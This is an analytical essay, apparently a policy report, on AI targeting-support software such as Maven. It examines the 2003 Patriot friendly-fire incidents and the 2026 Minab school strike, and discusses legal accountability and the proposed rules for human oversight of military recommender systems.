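For all three systems, people who know how the military used the software have published little about the results, and casualty monitors can't tell which strikes involved it. The Pentagon keeps secret how many early strikes Maven assisted. Airwars can record that a strike killed a family in Somalia, but not whether an algorithm, a drone operator or an informant first suggested the target.

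Officials have the records that would connect the two, but they have released mainly figures that reflect well on the software. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". This may be true, but the figures in its account cover staff, users, data sources and targets, not rigor or judgment quality. CSIS also based part of its description on Palantir's unpublished documentation, which is a good source for what the product is supposed to do but not for how often it is wrong.

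US forces used Maven for almost every strike in the Iran campaign, so there are too few strikes without it for a simple comparison. A better method would be to record whether software or a person first suggested each target. The Pentagon could then compare the two groups within the same month and under the same rules, and publish the share of targets in each that later proved wrong. Software might tend to find moving vehicles while people suggest buildings, so analysts would also have to compare targets of the same type. Publishing these figures would reveal very little about how Maven works.

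Such a study would need reliable casualty records, which the Pentagon is now less equipped to keep. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon cut key staff responsible for protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. According to a Politico report cited by Air Force Times, Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties shrank from ten people to one shortly before the command began striking thousands of targets in Iran.

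## Investigations of fatal errors: Patriot in 2003 and Minab in 2026

After a fatal error, investigators can often establish details missing from routine records, such as what the screen showed, what the crew could check and how long they had. The fullest public accounts concern Patriot, a US air defence system that shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The most important recent case is the US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which the Pentagon has investigated but not publicly explained.

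### A Tornado on the screen as a missile

Patriot's radar tracks flying objects, and its software classifies each one. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, so it is a recommender in the broad sense. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) says that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely.

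Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew then fired in self-defence.

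The software displayed the wrong symbol for the Tornado because its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad. They covered the many such missiles available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq, and the Tornado's flight path matched them as it began its descent. The inquiry found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

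The crew had few ways to check the symbol. The battery's encrypted IFF equipment was working, but the Tornado's had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no data link to show them the wider airspace.

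According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but even a minute is little time to relay a question through another battery. The Army had also trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF, found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody. The RAF inquiry agreed that an encrypted reply would have prevented the shooting, but it listed the IFF failure as only one of eight contributory factors. Five of the others concerned Patriot's criteria, rules of engagement, training, isolation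 and missing codes. By naming only the IFF failure, Central Command placed the fault in the British aircraft.

### A second look that didn't work

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks they wanted a second look before each engagement.

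On 2 April, eleven days after the first incident, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The new rule had added a human decision, but the director either didn't know or had forgotten that the software would fire automatically once a launcher was ready.

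Central Command's account differs on this point. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, and that the centre then ordered two missiles launched. Each report of a missile made the others "increasingly confident". The summary doesn't explain how they mistook an aircraft for something much faster, but Hawley's false track would explain it. Better identification is the main remedy if the launch was deliberate, but if it was an unintended result of the order, crews also needed a clearer indication of which mode they were in.

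An Army board recommended reprimanding the director, arguing that there was enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch, but Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley calls the board's reasoning hindsight bias.

### What changed after 2003

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, at least eight of them successfully. But the task force considered Patriot's largely automatic operation a poor match for the war. It would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missiles among about 41,000 coalition sorties. A system that mistook only one sortie in 1,000 for a missile would report about 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

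The task force recommended more operator control, better links between air defence systems, safe corridors for returning aircraft and a fix for encrypted IFF, which had already performed poorly in many training exercises. The senior officer who reviewed the RAF inquiry asked for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

The Army knew about part of the problem before the war. Hawley reports that operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but crew training and procedures did not reflect this. An Army board criticised training that consisted of "rote drills". The Army later changed its training and tested a larger coordination centre at battalion headquarters, because it no longer thought two people in a van could safely run an engagement.

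It then tested new software, partly to fix the faults exposed in Iraq. Friendly-fire errors and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in that test. The test crews were poorly prepared, so it is hard to tell how many of these problems were caused by the software. But the request to release the software largely left out the human problems.

Other air defence crews have made similar mistakes since. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US fighters in the Red Sea within about a minute and hit one of them. The investigation, quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the ship's command team could not help him regain it.

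### The school in Minab

The building that became the Shajareh Tayyebeh school was once part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore compare satellite pictures of the site in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. In 2013 the school and the base were in the same compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. A picture from December 2025 shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* adds that the watchtowers were gone, the walls were blue and pink, and the school had been online for years.

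The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the school building as part of the base. Central Command officers used DIA data to set the strike coordinates and, according to Just Security, did not check the coordinates against current images. Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school during morning lessons on the first day of the war. Just Security reports that there were three impacts and that, after the first, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room, where the second hit them. Later reports mention two missiles.

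Casualty figures for the Minab strike vary. Iranian state media counted at least 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people in total. Just Security gives at least 165 pupils, teachers and parents, while Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gives 175. Bloomberg's later figures are lower. In June it reported more than 120 pupils and 26 teachers killed, and in September at least 123 children. On any of these counts, the strike is the deadliest reported of the war (WSB, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 2026).

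*Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026) reposts Russian state broadcaster RT's summary of Bloomberg's June report. Bloomberg's sources said that in 2019 a US intelligence analyst recognised that the supposed naval site was an elementary school and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database that planners use for strikes, and the analyst's superiors missed the update. At least two databases of analysts' remarks lacked that connection. The summary is a weak source, but it fits CNN's description of mistakes going back years.

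CNN also reported that senior commanders had set aside warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was out of date. Its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this led directly to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The warnings were apparently embedded in the target data as prompts to recheck old entries.

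How serious this failure was depends partly on how many targets carried a warning, and nobody has published that number. If 20 of the first day's 1,000 targets had one, commanders ignored a specific signal. If 900 did, the warning would not have helped anyone pick out the dangerous entries, and the greater failure was not keeping the list as a whole up to date.

Either way, a check was feasible. The base was a fixed site that planners had probably selected long before the war. If it took 20 minutes to compare each target's entry with a recent picture, 21 people working eight-hour days could have checked 1,000 in two days.

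### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon reached a preliminary view of the strike within two weeks, but has been slow to go further. Analysts completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week. These stages cover basic questions such as whether the strike hit its intended target. The attack could have counted as a success at that point, because the missiles apparently hit the building that planners had chosen. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that, as of early July, commanders had not ordered the third stage, in which analysts examine all the available intelligence.

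CNN's sources gave two explanations for this. One said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation, which a general from outside Central Command was leading. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. Central Command also restricted access to interviews with those involved, though commanders still launching strikes might have learned from them.

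The independent investigators submitted their findings in April. In July, members of Congress demanded that the findings be released (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. Aides to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that it would not be released until after 3 November "at the earliest" (Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, citing Bloomberg). The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report by early December.

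Nine months is not unusually long for such a report. Britain took 14 months to publish its Tornado summary. The Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report* attributes part of the delay to a technical study of the aircraft's IFF and to trouble getting US data in a usable format. Central Command took 20 months to report on the F/A-18. In both cases, though, investigators were still waiting for evidence or a review, whereas the Minab report had been nearly finished for months when the Pentagon decided to hold it.

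### Conflicting accounts of AI's part

The first detailed account largely cleared AI. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) quotes former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base would have been on a list that people had built over decades. Human reviewers would also have looked at it 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision to compare old and new pictures for changes. On this account, AI might have caught the error, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for the check.

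Bloomberg's September report gave AI a larger role. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary in an openly partisan newsletter, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review and reported that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite pictures, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. Erfan's headline goes further by mentioning only AI among these four causes.

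The two accounts are compatible. People created the wrong entry years before the war, and the military may later have relied on software for checks that analysts used to do. According to Just Security, if Maven or a similar tool took in the old DIA codes without verifying them, it may have given the existing error "a false aura of analytical confidence". This is a hypothesis, and the same article notes that officials thought an AI cause unlikely.

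"Overreliance" could also refer to several failures. Officers may have trusted a ranking that included the school, assumed that the software had already checked the entry, or assigned fewer people to the review because the software was faster. These would need different remedies, and Erfan does not say in the summary which of them the reviewers found.

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that AI systems in the campaign had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. This is consistent with the September account, since software that passes on an old entry unchanged is also performing as programmed.

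In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Crootof (2026) argues against blaming the technology, even if it played a part. Crootof contends that the Pentagon used a deeply flawed process for choosing targets and had scrapped the means of improving it. From 2022 the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, and under Hegseth it eliminated their posts.

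The history of the building supports much of this argument. US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 without AI, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map. But the staffing cuts can explain only part of the failure at Minab. The entry was already wrong by 2016 and stayed wrong through the years when the civilian-harm programme was running, so the cuts did not create the error, though they may have removed a late chance to catch it. Crootof's argument also leaves open which part of the process to repair first, which depends partly on what the software did.

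### Data, display, time and review

The Patriot and Minab cases both began with a wrong classification that nobody corrected, but the people involved had very different opportunities to do so.

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Minab school, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Over-broad criteria, no IFF reply, one set of codes missing | False missile track | School still listed as part of a naval base |
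| Display | Symbol for an anti-radiation missile | Missile track, with the effect of "ready" apparently unclear | Not public |
| Time | Under ten seconds to about a minute | Very short | Years to correct the entry, then 24 to 48 hours for a last review |
| Review | Crew almost cut off from headquarters | Headquarters shared the error | Analyst's note did not arrive, warnings set aside |

The Patriot crews had to decide quickly. A delay might have saved the Tornado, but it could have been fatal if the missile had been real. The school was a fixed site, so waiting a day to check it would have done little harm. The extra time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look at new information. As Albergotti points out, reviewers who had only outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

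A second officer reading the same DIA entry would not have helped either. The 2019 analyst caught the mistake by examining the site itself. No independent check of this kind protected the F/A-18, because headquarters and both batteries were responding to what they took to be the same missile.

The largest gap in what is known about Minab concerns the display. The RAF inquiry describes the symbol that the Patriot crew saw, but no public account describes what Central Command's officers saw, including whether the screen gave the date of the entry or displayed the warning beside the target. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the officers ignored a visible warning or never saw one.

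### From causes to error rates

An investigation is good at showing how one event happened. The RAF inquiry knew the rules Patriot's software followed, so it could state confidently that an encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement. It is harder to establish what people would have done with better information, and the inquiry said only that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew "more likely" to recognise the Tornado. The Defense Science Board acknowledged that there was often too little data to determine exact causes.

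People can also draw opposite lessons from the same case. Crootof cites the USS Vincennes as an example of automation bias because the ship's combat system had given the Iranian airliner a fighter's icon. Kahn and colleagues instead stress that the crew disregarded correct information from the same system. Both can be right if the screen showed a wrong label alongside correct flight data.

Investigations cannot give an error rate, because they start from the errors. Hawley divides Patriot's two friendly-fire incidents by the 11 engagements US units made with it and gets 18%. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Dividing by the 41,000 coalition sorties instead gives one shootdown in 20,500. The first figure is how often Patriot hit a friend when it fired, and the second is the risk to a pilot on one flight. Neither would apply to another war. If Iraq had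 launched 90 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been 2% of engagements with the same software.

The figures for Iran are even less certain. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first month, according to O'Connor, so one known wrong target would be an error rate of 0.008%. By June, Airwars had tracked about 300 incidents of civilian harm in the war. If each were a US strike on a wrong target, the rate would be 2.3%. But Airwars often could not tell whether the United States or Israel was responsible, and a strike on a valid target can also kill civilians. Either count may also miss a strike on a wrong target that harms no civilians, such as an empty clinic.

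A study of fatal cases alone cannot show how dangerous old data is. An outdated entry contributed to the Minab strike, but hundreds of other entries of the same age may have been correct. The Pentagon could estimate how often entries are wrong by drawing 300 targets at random from its strike lists and having analysts who had not seen the original entries compare each target with satellite pictures from just before the attack. If they found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. If they found several, the dates of the entries would help show whether age was the problem.

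## Who answers for a decision that began as a suggestion

An error rate for the Pentagon's strike lists would show how often entries are wrong, but not who should answer when officers act on a wrong entry. That depends on who is legally responsible for the harm, whom a court, parliament or inspector can require to explain the decision, and who must fix the system.

The person who can explain a decision, the person who is legally liable for it and the person who can correct its cause may be different people. The officer who approved a strike may be the best person to explain it, but may have broken no law and have no power to correct the database. After a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, the British government published an explanation and the US Army changed its training, but US Central Command disciplined nobody.

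### How a ranked list bears on the law of attack

The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan and decide attacks, whatever tools they use. Most of the detail is in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as customary law.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives. A high place on a ranked list is weak evidence that a target qualifies, because a rank is relative. Suppose a tool ranks ten buildings by the chance that each is a weapons store. The top building could have a 30% chance or a 95% chance, and an officer who sees only the order can't tell which. In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions presumes that a house or school is not in military use, so the officer needs evidence about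 the building itself.

Proportionality bars an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Many ranking tools add up weighted scores, which is a different kind of test. Suppose a tool scores each option as military value plus speed minus civilian harm:

| Option | Military value | Speed | Civilian harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
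| A | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Option A ranks first because its speed offsets its civilian harm in the total score. In law, a short flight time can't make up for excessive harm unless it adds to the military advantage. There is no agreed unit for comparing lives with military advantage, so software can't determine what is excessive. But a designer can at least leave civilian harm out of the total score and show it separately.

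Attackers must also take feasible precautions. They have to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If several targets offer a similar advantage, the protocol also requires them to choose the one that endangers civilians least, although the United States does not regard this last duty as customary law. A ranked list could help by setting out alternatives that a hurried staff would miss. But it has to include an estimate of civilian harm for each target, and a list sorted by flight time may put the option safest for civilians far down.

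Whether a precaution is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, argues that a force can't choose a faster method of attack and then use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. This argument is persuasive for a fixed site like the school in Minab, but less so for a Patriot crew, because the incoming missile determines how long they have. Many cases fall in between, such as a mobile launcher that may drive away within the hour.

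Software can also make more precautions feasible. A headquarters might reasonably say that it had no time to compare 1,000 targets with recent pictures by hand, but it loses that excuse if a program could do a first comparison in seconds and pass only the doubtful cases to analysts.

Human Rights Watch argues that users who can't see when a system's inferences are unreliable can't meet their legal duties. That seems too strong. Commanders have long acted on reports from informants whose reasoning they could not inspect, and a well-tested tool backed by a separate source may be better evidence than an informant. But an officer can ask an informant's handler how the informant knows something. With software, the model's complexity, missing documentation or a company's trade secrets may hide the answer, and the officer may not know the tool's track record.

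### The argument that responsibility scatters

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for harm done by learning machines whose behaviour nobody can fully predict or control. The idea fits autonomous weapons fairly well, since they select and attack targets without further human action. A recommender is different because a person still approves the attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes the risk from recommenders as indirect, since a false identification causes harm only if somebody acts on it.

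For recommenders, the argument therefore depends on how the work is divided. The operator who forwarded the nomination assumed the database was right. The office that owns the database never ordered a strike and may have collected the entry for another purpose. The vendor's software displayed the entry exactly as stored. The commander followed an approved procedure and relied on the staff. Each of them can reasonably point to someone else, and perhaps no single fault is serious enough to punish.

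Over-reliance on the software makes this worse. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can become a "passive approver" of the system's recommendations. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023. They argue that tools presented as mere aids now help to identify, select and nominate targets, and could limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. If so, the law attributes these decisions to a person who has little part in making them.

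Responsibility was already spread across many people before this software existed. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research institute, points out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise. That arrangement also lets each planner blame someone else. But an investigator can ask planners for their reasons, whereas Clark considers it almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its answer.

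### The reply from command responsibility

Many officers would reply that there is no gap in accountability, because a commander answers for everything the unit does. On this view, choosing the tool, setting its threshold and deciding how many people review its output are all command decisions. Relying on the software is therefore also the commander's choice, and does not excuse the commander from responsibility for the result.

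This is a fair description of military practice, in which superiors can remove a commander without proving a crime. In criminal law, command responsibility is much narrower. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The doctrine therefore applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. Software can't commit one, and a commander who personally orders a strike is liable, if at all, for giving that order.

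### A stale entry approved in good faith

A hypothetical case shows the limits of each argument. A warehouse on a naval base became a clinic five years ago, but the official database still lists it as a warehouse. The software ranks it third among 40 targets. The commander has a day to decide, sees the label "naval storage", consults a military lawyer and approves the strike, which kills patients. The commander's state is a party to Additional Protocol I.

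The most obvious war crime here is intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects. A commander who honestly believed the building was a warehouse did not intend that. The Rome Statute also excuses a mistake of fact if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. Some courts have accepted recklessness for similar crimes, so ignoring a clear warning could change the result. Otherwise, probably nobody is criminally liable. Command responsibility doesn't apply, since no subordinate committed a crime either.

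That supports the argument about scattered responsibility, but software has little to do with it, since the result would have been the same if the commander had used an outdated paper map. Criminal law generally spares people who make honest mistakes, and a new rule for software alone would treat a commander who relied on software differently from one who made the same error with a map.

The state is in a weaker position than the commander. It is responsible for the acts of its armed forces, and it had a day in which somebody could have checked a recent picture. If that check was feasible, the state probably broke its duty to verify the target and owes reparation, even if no individual deserves punishment. If it was not feasible, the attack may have been lawful, and any payment to the families would be voluntary.

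Small changes to the facts give different answers.

| What happened | Legal responsibility | Who has the main repair to make |
|---|---|---|
| The screen showed that the entry was five years old | The commander may be at fault for not asking for a check, and the state probably is | The headquarters, by changing its approval procedure |
| The software stored the date but did not display it | The commander's mistake looks reasonable, but the state may still be at fault | The vendor and the office that specified the screen |
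| An analyst had reported the clinic, but the report never reached the database | The commander's mistake looks reasonable, but the state's own staff knew the truth | The database owner, by connecting the two tools |
| The clinic moved in the night before | Probably nobody is at fault | Possibly nobody, unless a faster final check is practical |

The third row resembles what Bloomberg's sources said about Minab. An investigator can't tell which row applies without a record of what the screen showed and the data behind it, and each person involved has a motive to favour a different row.

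Under command responsibility, the commander can explain the approval fairly well by describing what he or she saw and asked. But the commander is poorly placed to explain why the entry was five years old, and can't repair a database that belongs to another agency or code that belongs to a company. The force therefore needs to assign responsibility for each of those repairs before anything goes wrong.

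Victims would also find it hard to sue the vendor. In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects military contractors that followed reasonably precise government specifications and warned of the dangers they knew about. Whether the vendor repairs the system therefore probably depends on its contract with the government.

### Which rules reach decision support

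The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it goes into use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement for an urgent military need. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 now requires the department to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days.

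The directive can cover recommendations made inside a weapon, such as by a system that marks possible targets for the weapon's operator, but not those made by separate software like Maven. Whether the directive covers a wrong suggestion can therefore depend on whether the software that made it is part of the weapon, even when the suggestion is the same.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 covers the department's use of AI in general, including decision support. Basumallik and colleagues quote its statements that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". These statements set priorities for officials but don't establish who answers for a wrong suggestion, and they could make it harder for an officer to justify a delay for checking.

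Congress has considered using its defence bill for fiscal 2027 to close the gap. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The new policies would have to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including target development and the choice of weapons. They would sort systems by risk and set requirements for human intervention, testing, traceability and accountability. The section leaves most of the details to the secretary, and nobody would have to suspend a system in the meantime.

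Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, agreed in the same article that AI for planning "begs for legislative oversight", but worried that officials might not loosen restrictions promptly as the technology improved. The House draft partly addresses this concern by requiring periodic review and procedures for rapidly fielding a system after its software or data changes.

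The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, and keep records of target selection data and logic. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the responsibility requirement covers both autonomous weapons and military AI. A Senate bill published by the U.S. Congress similarly applies it to "any autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, buys or operates.

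In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains that the House draft failed to strengthen human control of autonomous weapons. The two drafts are more evenly matched on recommender systems, because the House draft covers them more explicitly but the Senate draft is more specific about what they must record.

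Both are committee drafts. The U.S. House of Representatives' later *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill in December 2026, so neither committee's wording was law.

British policy covers decision support more directly. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence published five principles for its use of AI, including human responsibility. In November 2024 it issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that applies across defence, not only to weapons. NATO's six principles, adopted in 2021, include clear human responsibility and traceability, but they are political commitments, so a victim could not sue a member state for breaking them.

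At the United Nations, the main talks on autonomous weapons don't focus on recommenders. General Assembly resolution 80/58 set up a separate round of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. In its briefing, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system. Informal exchanges can't bind states, and a broad moratorium has little chance while the United States is expanding Maven.

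| Rule | Does it reach software that only recommends? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only inside a weapon system | Last updated in 2023 |
| Pentagon AI memorandum | Yes, as general policy | Issued in January 2026 |
| House committee draft | Yes, explicitly | Not law |
| Senate committee draft | Yes, through its wording on AI | Not law |
| British JSP 936 | Yes | Issued in 2024 |
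| NATO principles | Yes | Adopted in 2021, not legally binding |
| UN resolution 80/58 | Yes, as part of military AI | Informal exchanges, no binding rules |

Blanchard and Bruun think governments could reasonably add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a new process for it, or give it no special treatment. Adding it to the existing talks would bring in diplomats who already know the subject, but it could slow negotiations that are already difficult.

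The rules need to be specific, whichever forum is chosen. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that objections to one kind of military system often don't apply to another, so policymakers should name the systems they mean. A duty to record every rejected option is sensible for software that nominates people as targets, but it would mostly waste effort for software that schedules spare parts.

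### What ministers learn about AI-derived intelligence

Many people may read an intelligence assessment before a minister acts on it, and each reader knows less about the software than the last. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned a study of this problem. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) carried out the study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute.

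Over seven months, the team held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mainly analysts, assessment staff and other officials. It then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials used the output of an invented but plausible machine learning system to respond to a simulated threat to an election.

The officials scrutinised AI-derived findings much more closely than they would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to determine its cause, and wanted other sources to confirm what it found. They would let it trigger an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action on its output alone. One participant felt unable to decide because they knew too little about AI.

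This caution differs from the quick approvals officers described with Lavender. But the exercise involved one scenario, a small group and no real deadline. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have behaved differently because researchers were watching. They also expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar, even though familiarity doesn't make a system more accurate.

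The study proposes simplifying the technical details in stages. An analyst would first reduce measures such as error rates and the origin of the training data to the model's accuracy and its past consistency, then combine those two into a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating would help determine the wording of the final assessment, which uses a standard scale called the Probability Yardstick.

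The last step is easy to get wrong because the reliability of a finding also depends on the base rate, as with SKYNET. Suppose 4% of items come from a hostile state, and a classifier is right about 95% of those items and 95% of the rest. Out of 1,000 items, it flags 38 of the 40 hostile ones and 48 of the 960 others, so a flagged item has a 44% chance of being hostile. On the yardstick, 44% is a "realistic possibility" and 95% is "almost certain", and a minister who received the wrong phrase would have no way to notice.

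Hughes and colleagues therefore make the analysts who write the assessment responsible for evaluating the model's measures and limits. The minister's copy might usually need to state only that AI played a part, with technical detail available on request and optional expert briefings before important decisions. This spares busy readers detail they can't use. In the exercise, however, officials with technical knowledge led the discussion and the others were left out of parts of it, so the officials who most need the technical detail may be the least likely to ask for it.

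The study also recommends common terms for describing uncertainty, training for analysts and ministers, and formal accreditation of AI systems used in assessment. In 2024 the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for such systems. Accreditation would give ministers some assurance about a model in general, but an analyst would still have to judge whether the model suited a particular question.

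Leaving AI out also carries a risk. British standards require assessments to be comprehensive, and Hughes and colleagues argue that an agency which ignores useful AI tools may fail that standard by missing patterns in data that no human team could read. An agency may therefore have to explain why it didn't use a tool, as well as why it trusted one.

### What oversight bodies can inspect

In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine the intelligence agencies' policies, spending and administration. It can also examine operations, mostly after they have finished, but ministers can withhold sensitive information from it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner has more direct access. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the commissioner can require agencies to provide documents and access to their systems when reviewing how they use intrusive powers such as interception.

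The commissioner's remit covers the use of those powers, not the quality of assessments. Inspectors could ask why an agency intercepted someone's calls after software suggested that person, but they would have less reason to ask why a ranking tool left a report out of a minister's briefing. Judicial commissioners also review ministers' decisions to issue warrants, so they may need to know whether an application rests on a machine's suggestion. Hughes and colleagues left the use of AI-derived intelligence in warrant applications to future research.

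In the United States, the intelligence committees of Congress and the agencies' inspectors general do comparable work. Access is useful to any of these bodies only if the relevant records exist. If a tool reorders its list every hour without saving earlier versions, even an inspector with full clearance can't see the ranking an analyst used in March.

### A record for reconstructing the decision

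A useful record would let an investigator rebuild what the person saw and what the system held back.

| Part of the record | What to keep | What it would show in the clinic case |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Source, version and last check of each entry, with any corrections waiting | Whether someone already knew about the clinic |
| Software | Version, thresholds, ranking weights and any prompt | Why the building came third |
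| List | Items shown, in order, and those filtered out | Whether the commander saw safer alternatives |
| Screen | Confidence figures, dates and warnings as displayed | Whether the age of the entry was visible |
| People | Time spent, length of the queue, approvals, overrides and reasons | Whether anyone had time to question the entry |
| Outcome | Later findings and repairs | Whether someone corrected the entry |

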